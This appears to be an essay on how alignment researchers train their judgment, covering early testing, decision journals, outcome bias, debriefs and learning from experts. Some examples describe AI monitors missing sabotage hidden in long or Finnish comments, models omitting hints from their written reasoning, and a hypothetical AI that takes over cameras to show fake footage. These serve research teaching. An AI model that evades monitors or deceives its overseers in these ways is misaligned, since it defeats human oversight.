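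### Looking for the fatal flaw early

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, saw newcomers read a few papers, form an ambitious plan and spend months on the details before finding that the parts did not work as expected. In *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* (2022), Chan urges them to test their beliefs early, either with experiments or with a theory precise enough to prove new theorems about. Writing code counts as a test only once it produces a result that could show the researcher to be wrong.

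Chan learned this from failed projects. One used Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to represent their own uncertainty, to learn what people value. Chan trusted a series of impressive papers about these networks and worked for several months without results. An engineer in the same research group later found that many of the algorithms, including Chan's, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions.

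Suppose a toy test takes one day and has a 50% chance of ending a project that would otherwise take 60 days. Running it first cuts the expected time from 60 days to 1 + 0.5 × 60 = 31. Even a 2% chance of ending the project would justify the day, since 2% of 60 days is 1.2 days. This assumes that the test never rejects a good idea, but a toy version can also fail because of a bug or a bad setting.

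Chan also suggests replacing any difficult part of a project that is not in doubt with something easier. Someone studying a debate protocol, in which AI models argue against each other, can first have people play the models. If people can't make the protocol work, models probably can't either. The next step might be to try an existing model with a well-designed prompt before training a new one. In response to a comment from Scott Emmons, Chan later added that results on toy examples are not enough by themselves.

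Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, gives a more specific order for work on language models in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024):

1. Send 10 to 100 chat messages to various models and adjust the prompt.
2. Add examples of the desired behavior to the prompt.
3. Sample many answers and keep the best one according to an automatic score.
4. Train the model further on examples.
5. Use reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good answers, only as a last resort.

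Perez estimates that testing ideas as quickly as possible can yield at least ten times as much information in the same amount of time. Experiments that a researcher runs often should take no more than about 16 hours, so that she can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and have the next one ready by night. To save time, Perez suggests cutting test sets to 1,000 examples or even 300. If a model misbehaves 30% of the time, 300 examples give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points and 1,000 give about 3. Either test set is large enough to detect a large effect but too small to distinguish two methods that perform similarly.

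Fast feedback trains judgment only when researchers already have an explanation in mind that the results can correct. Chan describes the mistake of accepting whatever the experiments show without trying to understand why, which leaves researchers searching almost blindly for small improvements.

Chan reviewed the advice in December 2024 and still agreed with it, but no longer actively recommended the post, partly because alignment research had become much more experimental. In *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, Chan adds that most of these posts took about three hours to write and that some readers need the opposite advice.

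### A two-day example

Whether people can keep an AI system safe by reading its written reasoning is far too broad a question for a short project. A researcher can instead ask whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. She can add a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C," where C is wrong. When the model switches to C, she checks whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

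1. She predicts that the model will leave out the hint in 20% of the switches. She also writes down a stopping rule: stop if the figure is below 10%, spend two more weeks if it is above 30%, and otherwise take one extra day, once.
2. She tries 20 questions by hand. If fewer than two answers switch, the hint is too weak and she tries another. After three weak hints, she drops the project.
3. Overnight, she runs 300 questions once with the hint and twice without it. Comparing the two runs without the hint shows how often answers change by chance.
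4. On the second day, she reads the reasoning behind every switch and counts how often it leaves out the hint.

Suppose the model switches to the hinted answer on 75 questions and its reasoning omits the hint on 30 of them. That rate of 40% (95% interval 30% to 51%) looks like a reason to continue, but 15 answers also changed to the hinted option between the two runs without a hint. About 15 of the 75 switches may therefore be unrelated to the professor, and for those, omitting him from the reasoning was correct. If all 15 are among the omissions, the rate falls to 15 out of 60, or 25%. She takes the extra day to repeat each question several times and find the ones where the hint reliably changes the answer.

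The experiment can teach her:

- how often this model leaves out this kind of hint, and whether the effect is large enough to study
- how much the model's answers vary by chance
- whether her prediction was any good

It cannot teach her:

- whether the model would hide a harmful plan
- how later models will behave
- whether monitoring written reasoning deserves a year of work

Her experiment may not even have been a good way to narrow the question. A model can follow a hint without writing about it, but it may need to work through a complicated plan in writing to carry it out. If so, the experiment left out the feature that matters most for safety, which is the model's need to reason in writing.

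### What short projects can mislead about

Short projects favor questions with quick answers. As a partial remedy, the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests "20/80 projects" in *Research Taste Exercises*. In these, a researcher does 80% of the work for 20% of the goals. She looks for a problem that contains the main obstacle, even if the result will not sound impressive. In the example, she could give the model a task that it fails without written reasoning, add a secret second aim, and see whether someone reading the reasoning notices it. That might take two weeks instead of two days, but it would test the more important case.

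Barak's approach depends on knowing what the main obstacle is, which is a strategic judgment. A fast experiment on the wrong obstacle will not reveal the mistake. Some questions also have no small version yet, though they may later. Chan notes that many conceptual research projects of 2022 had become empirical by late 2024.

Practice in stopping projects may also teach a researcher to give up on good ideas that are slow to show results. Suppose 20% of her ideas are good, and two weeks of work produce encouraging results for 40% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. Of 24 projects, about five are good, and two good projects and two bad ones look encouraging. If she continues only those four, half will succeed, compared with 20% of all her ideas, so her stopping rule seems to work well. But she has dropped three of her five good ideas and will probably never find out that they were good.

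She could check by continuing a few randomly chosen dropped projects. At three a year, though, she would have less than a 40% chance of picking any of the good ones. A team that pooled the results of its checks would learn faster.

Researchers disagree about how much they learn from being stuck. The blogger jwuphysics (2025) suggests in *The benefits of slow growth, misguided rabbit holes, and painful mistakes* that frustration and seemingly aimless pursuits may teach the most important lessons. Andy Matuschak, whose suggestions Olah collected, describes rushing to carry out an idea as soon as it looks feasible, when waiting longer often leads to a deeper version. By contrast, a commenter on Perez's tips argues that failing to get one idea to work in deep learning teaches little that applies elsewhere, so the point of speed is to reach the rare idea that does generalize. A reply adds that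 language models offer so many easy opportunities that a stuck researcher should usually move on.

If the commenter is right, 20 failed sprints help a researcher find a good project but train her judgment much less than one would expect from 20 attempts. Perez seems to use prototypes partly in place of strategic judgment. In the 2024 interview *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez reports having no particularly strong intuitions about alignment and trying things out instead. Perez also roughly weights getting ideas to work quickly at 70% of what makes a good collaborator, and high-level direction at only 10%. These weights suit junior researchers whose supervisor sets the direction, but they don't address where those researchers will learn to set it themselves.

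Fast feedback may also make researchers more alike. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Two rules for good research taste* that taste converges because it comes from repeated contact with reality. Extending the frontier, he argues, takes novelty or relentless optimization. If everyone practices on the same few models, they may also develop the same blind spots.

### Sprints and fellowships

Fellowships combine short trials with one longer project. MATS, the best-known alignment fellowship, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a main program of 10 to 12 weeks for 120 fellows, with a research plan due midway and a possible extension of 6 to 12 months. Dozens of researchers in the program's largest group of mentors pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some before stating their preferences.

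Nanda's part of MATS uses increasingly long trials. For the group that started in late 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours on a problem of their choice. About 32 joined a five-week online phase that ended with a two-week sprint in pairs, and about eight went on to write papers over 12 weeks. MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, teaches the same approach in an eight-week program. Its aims include prioritizing experiments by how much information they provide and making them fast.

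Some MATS mentors assign the project and leave only the tactical decisions to the fellow, who then learns little about choosing questions. A 12-week project is closer in length to the long projects in the comparison than to the short ones, so a fellowship's success would not show that doing many short projects works.

MATS has published good results, but they are weak evidence that it improves research judgment. It reports 446 fellows and more than 150 papers over four years, and about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. In an earlier extension program, 75% of the 36 fellows published their results in some form. But MATS is selective, with about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 offers in summer 2026, and many of those it accepts might have done well anyway. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, 32 credited the program with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with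 strengthening their résumé and 24 with professional connections. The survey did not ask about judgment separately, and satisfied alumni were probably more likely to answer.

Scores for fellows' research plans may not be a better measure of strategic judgment. According to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026), their correlation with mentors' ratings was 0.23 in one cohort, 0.11 in the next and 0.06 in the third, and their correlation with whether fellows later published was between −0.03 and 0.08. The plans may measure something that mentors' ratings and publications don't, or the scores may be mostly noise. Mentors' ratings don't help much in telling which is true, because MATS (2026) found that they mostly reflect a single overall impression of the fellow.

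None of these figures isolates the effect of project length, because none compares similar fellows on short and long projects. A test that MATS used for admissions might help measure that effect. In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors later ranked 47% of those in the top category as candidates they might accept, compared with 12% of those rated below expectations. The test scores show what applicants could do on arrival. To learn whether short projects improve that ability, MATS would have to randomly assign fellows to short or long projects and test them again at the end.

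## Research logs, decision journals and retrospectives

A researcher who has finished a 12-week project knows how it turned out, but she may not remember what she expected in week three or which options she turned down. Without those details, she can't tell whether a good result came from a good choice. Three kinds of record preserve different parts of the story:

| Record | When she writes it | What it contains |
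|---|---|---|
| Research log | While working | What she ran and what she saw, including settings, failed runs and results she ignored |
| Decision journal | Before acting on a choice | The options, her reasons and what she expects to happen |
| Retrospective | After a project or a phase of one | What happened, why, and what she will do differently |

A research log records which experiment a researcher ran, but not the alternatives she considered. A decision journal records those alternatives, but not the experimental settings that later turn out to matter. A retrospective written without either depends on her memory, which hindsight bias distorts. Nanda advises researchers to keep a log and suggests weekly reviews, based on experience rather than experimental evidence.

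### What to put in a decision entry

Writing an entry for every choice would take a researcher too long. One or two entries a week are probably enough, covering choices that commit her to at least a day of work.

Suppose a researcher is comparing three monitors, which are AI models that read a coding agent's work and flag sabotage. The best monitor catches 80% of the sabotage overall, but only 19 of 30 cases (63%) in files with very long comments. She can investigate this anomaly or finish the comparison she planned.

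| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and question | March 3. Investigate the misses or finish the comparison? Draft due March 17. |
| Evidence so far | 19 of 30 caught in files with comments over 500 words, 80% overall. Found after splitting the results into 20 groups. |
| Options | (a) Finish the comparison, six days. (b) Drop it and study the misses. (c) Test the misses for one day, then decide. |
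| Choice and reason | (c). If long comments hide sabotage, the comparison uses tasks that are too easy. |
| Best argument against | With 20 groups, one could easily look bad by chance. |
| Forecast | 30% that deleting the comments raises the catch rate by at least 15 points on 100 new tasks with equally long comments. |
| When to stop | If the rise is smaller, finish the comparison. |
| Review date | May 15 |

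The number of groups affects how strong the evidence is, but it is easy to leave out, and two months later she will probably remember only the striking group. If the monitor really caught 80% of sabotage in every group, it would catch 19 or fewer out of 30 in a given group only about 2.6% of the time. With 20 separate groups, though, the chance that at least one would look this bad is 40%.

If the project fails, the researcher can check whether the argument she recorded against her choice mentioned the problem that caused the failure. If it did, she gave the problem too little weight; if it didn't, she missed the problem and may need to show her plans to more people. She can score the forecast in the entry along with those for her experiments.

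### Outcome bias

Even a researcher who has kept a good record of a decision may judge it by how it turned out. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision higher when it succeeds than when it fails. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in five studies in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, together with the results, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result should not have affected their ratings.

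One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If 70 is the life expectancy of patients who survive surgery, he can expect 13.8 more years with the operation (0.92 × 15) and 10 without it. Choosing the operation is reasonable whether or not it fails.

The first experiment had only 20 students, and each saw many versions of the decisions, so some remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated the experiment with 692 people who each read a single version. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated a physician's decision to operate 1.81 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The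 differences between success and failure were 1.1 and 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the first experiment.

Part of this may be a considered view rather than a mistake. Aiyer and colleagues asked people whether the outcome should count, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). But people who said it should not count still showed a difference of 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.21 to 1.08).

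A dated forecast does not stop a researcher from judging a decision by its outcome. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch describe outcome bias and hindsight bias as independent effects on how people evaluate decisions in *Looking back on the London Olympics*. A researcher can know from her journal that she gave a project a 40% chance of success and still feel that starting it was foolish because it failed.

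Ignoring the outcome would also be a mistake, because she is less sure of the odds than the students were. Suppose half of her choices are sound and succeed 50% of the time, and the other half are poor and succeed 20% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the choice was poor rises from 50% to 62% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5)). The failure is a reason to look more closely at the decision, but it is weak evidence that the decision was bad.

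### A retrospective step by step

The researcher studying monitors spent her day on the test. The monitor caught 78 of the 100 new cases when the comments were included and 81 when they weren't, so she went back to the comparison and finished her draft. In May, another lab reports that monitors often miss sabotage in files with very long comments, and she feels that she threw away a discovery.

1. She reconstructs what she knew. Before thinking about the new paper, she rereads her entry and the log for that week. On March 3, her only evidence was one weak group out of 20.
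2. She judges the decision separately from the outcome. She shows the entry to a colleague who hasn't heard about the other lab and asks which option he would have chosen. He also picks the one-day test. Spending a day on something that could easily have been chance, with a draft due in two weeks, was a sound decision.
3. She sorts the causes into luck, execution and judgment, as Nanda suggests. It was bad luck that another lab was working on the same question. The log also reveals an error in execution. Her plan called for comments over 500 words, but the script that made the new tasks had cut them to 50, so the test never recreated the anomaly. Her judgment was good about the choice itself, but worse about the result. A catch rate of 78% with the comments in place was almost the same as the overall rate, which should have told her that the anomaly had not reappeared.
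4. She writes one rule to test next time: "Before testing the cause of an anomaly, check that it reappears in the new data." She will apply it to the next five anomalies and note whether it changes what she does. If it never does, she can drop it.

Without the log, she would probably have concluded that she should always chase anomalies. She could waste weeks on chance results by following that rule, and it would not have fixed the script.

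### One failed project and several lessons

Lawrence Chan's short retrospective on the failed Bayesian neural networks project covers what Chan believed and why, how long the work took, what turned out to be wrong, and the rule Chan drew, which was to test beliefs early. Chan's later review of that rule is also worth copying.

These details let a reader judge the decision separately from its outcome. Chan could have run a quick toy test at the start, so skipping it would have been a mistake of judgment even if the algorithms had worked. With a journal entry from the first week, Chan could also have compared the alternatives and the odds as they looked at the time.

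The same failure would fit several other lessons:

- Bayesian neural networks are useless for alignment.
- Impressive papers are a bad basis for a project.
- A researcher should give up after a month without results.
- Projects need an experienced engineer from the beginning.

One project cannot show which of these explanations is right, because it would have failed under any of them. Chan had other failed projects to draw on, which is one reason to take the rule about early testing more seriously.

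Reviewing a batch of projects helps because it includes cases where a false lesson would have done harm. Suppose a researcher looks back on 12 projects, of which four failed and eight succeeded. After a month, three of the failures and five of the successes had produced nothing. A rule of giving up at that point would have spared her three failures but also ended five projects that went on to succeed. Reviewing only the failures could have made the rule look sound, because she would not have seen the successes it would have ended.

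A batch can mislead her too if she searches it for patterns. Suppose it contains six successes and six failures, and each project has a 50% chance of having some feature unrelated to success. That feature has about a 2.4% chance of appearing in at least five projects of one kind and at most one of the other. If she checks 20 independent features like this, the chance that at least one shows such a split is about 38%. So she should treat any pattern she finds as a prediction to test on her next batch. Since long projects are few, it makes sense to review short ones or pool records with colleagues.

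### Evidence from after-action reviews

The best-studied kind of retrospective is the after-action review, or debrief, which began in the military and later spread to hospitals. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, lists the usual questions: what people expected to happen, what happened, what went well and why, and what they can improve and how.

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people or teams. Debriefs raised performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, and by 0.71 for individuals. The average debrief took about 18 minutes.

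Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a 25% improvement. That figure, like the other percentages they report, matches a gain in percentile rank. An effect of 0.67 moves an average performer from the 50th percentile to about the 75th, which could mean a small or a large change in the number of errors, for example.

The effect also depends on which studies are included and how they measured performance. It falls to 0.54 without three outliers, which had effects between 2.8 and 4.7. The effect was 0.58 in studies with objective measures and 1.07 in those with subjective ratings. Many studies did not assign people at random, and 29 of the 46 samples only compared people with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain could have come from practice. However, samples with a separate control group showed an effect at least as large (0.72).

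Keiser and Arthur's later analysis of 61 studies, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), found an average effect of 0.79. It covered a wider range of outcomes, including attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, so the higher figure does not mean that performance improved more.

The evidence conflicts on whether a review needs somebody else to lead it, which matters for someone who works alone. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but the lower figure comes from two samples totalling 53 people or teams. Keiser and Arthur found that reviews without a facilitator worked especially well for teams, and when participants had an objective record such as a video. According to QIC-WD's summary, individuals did better when an expert led the review, and in that case the objective record mattered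 less.

*Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a small randomized pilot, found no significant difference between the two methods. Teamwork improved by 1.2 points on a 10-point scale with a facilitator and 1.4 points without one. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.1 points in favor of self-guided debriefing to 0.7 in favor of a facilitator, so either method could still have a useful advantage.

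A researcher can ask a more experienced colleague to lead the review when possible, and keep a detailed log for when nobody is available.

### How closely this resembles research

Forty of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples came from simulations, and 28 came from medicine. A team that has just treated a simulated patient can discuss what went wrong and try again the same day. Its instructors usually know the correct procedure. A researcher choosing a project has neither advantage.

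The six samples from real settings showed a somewhat smaller effect (0.56), but the difference disappears when the outliers are removed. However, *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, a study of undergraduate psychology courses, found that discussion groups that held reviews over a semester did not improve their performance. A semester of coursework is closer to a research project than a simulated emergency is, although one null result is weak evidence by itself.

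Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also excluded diaries and solitary reflection. Their definition of a debrief requires information from several team members, or from one person and an outside source such as an observer or a video. Their effect sizes therefore do not apply to a private decision journal. They are most relevant when two or three collaborators review yesterday's experiment with the log open and can run a better version that afternoon.

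### Evidence from written reflection

Experiments in which people write on their own are closer to keeping a journal. *Learning by Thinking* (Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues, 2014) compared reflection with extra practice, and its 2023 revision covers ten experiments with 4,340 people. Most people preferred to practice when they had the choice, but reflection often helped them more, mainly early in learning and once they had enough experience to reflect on.

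Lafayette College's *Improve Your Learning* describes an experiment in which people searched grids of numbers for two that added up to 10. Some then spent three minutes writing about their strategies, some practiced on more puzzles, and others watched a cooking video. Those who wrote solved more of the later puzzles than either of the other groups, and those who practiced did no better than those who watched the video.

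In the other experiment, at a customer support company in India, some new employees spent the last 15 minutes of each training day writing about at least two key lessons, while others continued training. Those who wrote did 23% better on the final test, according to an early report by the Global Network for Advanced Management (2015). Todesco, in *Thinking About It Beats Repeating It*, puts the gain at about 20% and adds that the writing group's customer satisfaction scores were still higher a month later. The gain seemed to come from understanding the task better, not from greater confidence. Another group also spent five minutes explaining their lessons to a colleague, but did not do significantly better than those who only wrote.

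The size of this effect is uncertain because Di Stefano and colleagues assigned whole training groups of 10 to 25 people to each condition. Todesco mentions about a hundred trainees, which would make only four to ten groups, so one unusually good trainer could have produced much of the difference.

The other reason concerns one of the researchers, Francesca Gino. After an 18-month investigation, Harvard Business School concluded that Gino had committed academic misconduct, The Harvard Crimson reports. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies wrongdoing. None of this shows that the reflection experiments are unsound, but an independent replication would make them much easier to rely on.

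Even if the results hold up, the trainees were learning material with known answers, so someone who wrote down a false lesson about a customer's software could find out at the next call or on the final test. An alignment researcher who wrongly writes that a method failed because the model was too small may believe it for years, so her retrospective should end with a rule she can test.

A field experiment by Rigolizzo and Zhu (2020), reported in *Motivating reflection habits and raising employee awareness of learning*, is closer to rereading a journal. They asked 136 employees of an international bank to write reflections twice a week, and studied whether being able to review earlier entries affected how much people engaged with later ones and how aware they became of chances to learn. An experiment would also have to measure the quality of later decisions to show whether a decision journal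 improves judgment.

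## Learning how strong researchers reason

A researcher's log and journal contain only the clues she noticed and the options she thought of. A stronger researcher might have noticed something else in the same results. People are often poor at explaining their own skill, so asking that person how they do it may not teach her much.

### Why experts struggle to explain themselves

Much expert judgment is recognition. Chess masters know an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces by sight, far more than anyone could list. Kahneman and Klein report that the fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of only one option, imagined how it would play out, and changed it if they saw a problem. A commander asked why he rejected the alternatives may have to make up a reason, because he never considered any.

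In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can report what they are paying attention to, but steps often become automatic with repetition, and people stop paying attention to them. A beginner who checks a graph for errors can describe each check, but her mentor, who has read thousands of graphs, may just see that something is wrong.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson raised a more serious objection in 1977. When people explained afterwards why they acted as they did, they were no better than outside observers at identifying what influenced them. A mentor could likewise sincerely give a plausible explanation of his own taste that doesn't match how he actually judges research.

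Ericsson and Simon accept these findings but attribute them to the questions people were asked. People can only guess when asked to report something they never paid attention to. They report more accurately when they say what is in their minds as they work.

### Thinking aloud

A think-aloud protocol is a record of someone voicing their thoughts while they work on a task. According to Ericsson and Simon, people can say words that are already in mind, or put a mental image into words, without changing the course of their thinking. Asking them for reasons can change it, because they have to look for information they would otherwise have ignored. People who think aloud while answering trick questions do about as well as those who answer silently.

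Details also make a mentor's account more believable. A mentor who answers "yes" when asked whether he suspected a bug may be reconstructing what he must have thought. But if he mentions unprompted that two training runs had identical losses for the first ten steps, the researcher can check the log.

A researcher can record how a mentor reasons by giving him results he hasn't seen and asking him to say whatever comes to mind, without explaining it. She can save her questions for the end and ask about particular moments, such as why he scrolled back to the second graph. The recording will still lack the steps he takes automatically.

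Reading records of how stronger students reason can improve performance. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes a 1950 project in which Benjamin Bloom and Lois Broder recorded college students thinking aloud during difficult multiple-choice tests. When they didn't know an answer, weak students skipped the question or guessed, while strong students eliminated options first. Reducing four options to two raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%. Bloom and Broder then gave the weak students the strong students' records and let them find the differences for themselves, and the weak students' scores rose.

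### Asking about one incident

Some of what experts know can be learned only by interviewing them. In cognitive task analysis, a family of semi-structured interviews, the interviewer asks experts about specific incidents to work out which clues they used.

The best-known case is that of neonatal nurses who recognized infections before blood tests detected them. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter took the nurses through particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a new nurse who relied on her general training would have misread them. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) used the same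 approach for necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, and again found knowledge missing from nursing textbooks.

In controlled studies up to 2013, people taught using cognitive task analysis outperformed people taught in other ways by 0.87 standard deviations on average. An effect of that size means that a randomly chosen person from the first group would outperform one from the second about 73% of the time. However, there were few studies, and the effect varied substantially with the interview method and the kind of training.

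In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah recommends interviewing researchers about why they work on their problems, how they pick them, and what their big picture is. Olah suspects that students who meet a visiting researcher would learn more from asking these questions than from pitching their own projects. Some interviews are already public, including one with Caspar Oesterheld about conceptual research, listed on LessWrong.

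"How do you pick problems?" is the kind of general question that worried Ericsson and Simon, because it invites a theory. A researcher can follow it with questions about one decision:

- What was the last project you dropped, and what did you see just before you dropped it?
- What else could that result have meant?
- What would a new student have missed?
- What result would have made you continue?

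Blood tests showed whether a nurse's hunch was right, but a researcher may describe in detail the clues behind a choice that turns out to be wrong.

### ShadowBox

Interviews take up a lot of an expert's time. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised a way for many trainees to learn from experts who are not in the room. Klein and his colleagues developed it into ShadowBox:

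1. Trainees read about a realistic situation, which stops at several decision points.
2. At each one, they rank three to six options, such as actions to take or clues to watch, and write down their reasons.
3. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, including a minority view if the experts disagreed.
4. They write down what the experts noticed that they had missed.

Klein and Borders regard the match between the rankings as a "hook" that keeps people interested. They expect the learning to come from comparing reasons.

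Three evaluations measured how closely trainees' choices matched the panel's:

| Trainees | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 new fire officers | One day | 86.9 with expert feedback, 73.6 without |
| About 60 Marines | 3 hours | 59% of top choices matched with feedback, 44% without |
| 30 Army lieutenants | 47 minutes on average | Matches rose from 48% to 58%, no comparison group |

The study of Marines is the most informative. Both groups ranked options and wrote reasons, so the gain seems to come from seeing the experts' answers. The difference of 15 percentage points is about half a decision per scenario, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 27 points. Everyone who received feedback was at one base, while the comparison group came from two, so assignment was not fully random. Eight of the 29 Marines who received feedback matched the experts less well at the end than at the start.

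All these scores measure agreement with experts, and Klein and Borders say they don't know how such agreement translates into performance on the job. They also began the Marine study with eight experts but excluded five because their answers did not fit the approach the training was meant to teach, which was to win civilians' trust. All five had extensive combat experience.

A military can decide that it wants its soldiers to win trust, but alignment researchers don't yet know which research approach is right. A panel of experts chosen for sharing one approach would teach trainees that approach, and the trainees' scores would rise whether or not it worked. A lab could avoid some of this problem by using decisions from finished projects, recruiting the panel from rival groups, and showing trainees the experts' answers and then what happened. Nobody seems to have tested this version on alignment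 researchers.

### Predicting and paraphrasing a mentor

A researcher with a mentor can do a smaller version of the exercise every week. Nanda advises her to predict the mentor's answer and reasons. He also advises her to repeat the mentor's argument in her own words, ask what she has missed, and try again until the mentor accepts her version. He counts this paraphrasing among his most effective ways of learning from people.

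Suppose a researcher plans to train a model to admit its mistakes, and her mentor objects that the data is too clean. She paraphrases his objection as "You think the model will do worse on messy data." He says his concern is actually that every example in her data contains a mistake, so the model could learn to apologize every time. Without the paraphrase, she might have added spelling errors to her data and left the real problem unfixed.

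Nanda describes his doubt about an attractive hypothesis as a sense of instability. He asks himself where the feeling comes from, what he would expect to see if the suspected flaw were real, and which experiment would test for it. A researcher can ask a mentor the same questions when the mentor can say only that a result "feels off."

Olah's exercise of having a mentor rate ideas from 1 to 10 also becomes more informative with one more column. In the military evaluations, trainees recorded both what they would do and what they thought the experts would do. A researcher can likewise write down her own score and her guess at the mentor's:

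| Idea | Her score | Her guess at his score | His score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether comments in Finnish fool a monitor | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Repeat a lie-detection result on a newer model | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Develop a theory of when models hide their goals | 8 | 3 | 3 |

She should spend most of the meeting on the first idea, because he knows or believes something that she didn't anticipate. On the other two, she predicted his view and still disagrees. She may be right, so she should look for evidence that could settle the question before changing her score. Without her predictions, she would have only her own scores and his, and the theory would look like her worst mistake.

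### A research diary as an exercise

Public research journals let people practice without a mentor. In late 2023, the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa began *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, a near-daily account of successes and failures, partly so that others could compare their research process with Kwa's. The December 5 entry makes a good exercise.

**Reading up to the surprise.** Kwa was testing a method for finding circuits, the parts of a neural network that do a particular job. Researchers had built the test network from a known program for reversing a sequence, so they knew its circuit had 11 connections. To test a smaller circuit, the method replaces the signals in all the other connections with signals from a different input. If the output is still right, those connections seem unnecessary. The method found a circuit with only two connections that worked almost perfectly.

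**Pause and predict.** The reader gives each explanation a probability and chooses a first check:

- The code has a bug.
- The method is cheating, for example by letting information through connections it was supposed to block.
- The other connections carry the same signals for every input, so replacing them changes nothing.
- The published 11-connection circuit is wrong.

**The reader then reads on and compares.** Kwa suspected a bug and spent much of a week confused, writing more and more tests, but the two-connection circuit was correct. One component gave the same output for every valid input, and the information about each item's position was also the same across inputs, so replacing these signals had no effect.

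Suppose the reader gave 70% to a bug and 10% to the correct explanation. A bug was a reasonable first guess, so she should ask whether her first check would have told the explanations apart, rather than conclude that she trusts code too little. More tests of the code could rule out bugs one at a time, but comparing the replaced signals for two inputs would have pointed directly to the answer. She can write down a rule to try, which is to check that a replacement differs from the original before interpreting the test.

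An earlier entry tests a related habit. Kwa had altered KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to choose the worst possible moves, and a surprisingly small change seemed to be enough. After about 14 days of work, Kwa displayed the moves on a board, saw that the program was just playing in one of two corners, and regretted not checking sooner. In both cases, the impressive number was real but had a trivial explanation.

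To practice strategic judgment, a reader can stop at the November 25 entry, where Kwa argues that better ways of finding circuits would be useful, partly because they could help remove dangerous abilities from a model. The reader then writes down the strongest objection she can think of. Three days later, Kwa reports learning from a conversation with another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, that someone who wants to remove abilities should perhaps work on that directly. Kwa took this seriously but was unconvinced by another idea from the same conversation. In this exercise the reader compares her answer with an opinion, whereas the December entry let her compare it with a result.

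### Recorded research sessions

Diaries leave out most of the small decisions. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda filmed himself investigating whether a small language model could work out the order of words without being given their positions. He found that a two-layer model could. He spends 15 minutes of the video trying to find out why the training error kept jumping.

A group of five viewers paused the video to predict what would come next. Another viewer realized that they had been running experiments without any theory of what the network was doing, so they didn't know what to try next even when a graph was interesting. Nanda agreed that hypotheses help but warned against becoming overconfident in a wrong one. He added that exploring first with standard tools is valid but harder.

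Viewers also caught things Nanda had missed. One traced the jumps to a likely coding error, "max" where it should have been "min," which made the training steps keep growing instead of leveling off. Another pointed out that an earlier paper had already found the effect in other models. A student who stops the video at the first jump and looks for the cause is therefore checking the expert's work as well as learning from it.

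Nanda's unrecorded work may be less orderly than the work in his video. He chose a small, self-contained question because it would make a good example, and he wouldn't have published the video if it had been too much of a mess. He was also explaining himself to an audience, which can change how a person thinks, according to Ericsson and Simon.

### Learning from a method on paper

Conceptual research rarely produces a result that could be shown in a video. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano, who works on alignment theory, describes a way to get feedback faster. He alternates between proposing a training method and telling a plausible story about how it could produce an AI that deliberately deceives people. One such story is enough to reject the method, and thinking of one is often quicker than fully working out how the method would behave in practice.

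In one example, an AI predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. A reader can pause there and write her own story of how this fails. In Christiano's story, the AI understands the world better than the people rating the videos, and it finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows fake footage that looks better than any real future.

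Comparing the stories shows the reader what she missed, and adding detail to either one can expose errors in it. For a later proposal, Christiano imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, then realized that this was impossible if the computer running the simulation was part of that world. A more realistic version of the story still showed the same basic problem with the proposal.

This exercise trains people to find possible failures, but not to judge how likely they are. Christiano doesn't know whether or when the camera story would come true. Some critics doubt that stories about such simplified AIs are useful. Christiano replies that if a method fails for simple ways of thinking, it will probably fail for complicated ones too.

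### Mentors and their protégés' success

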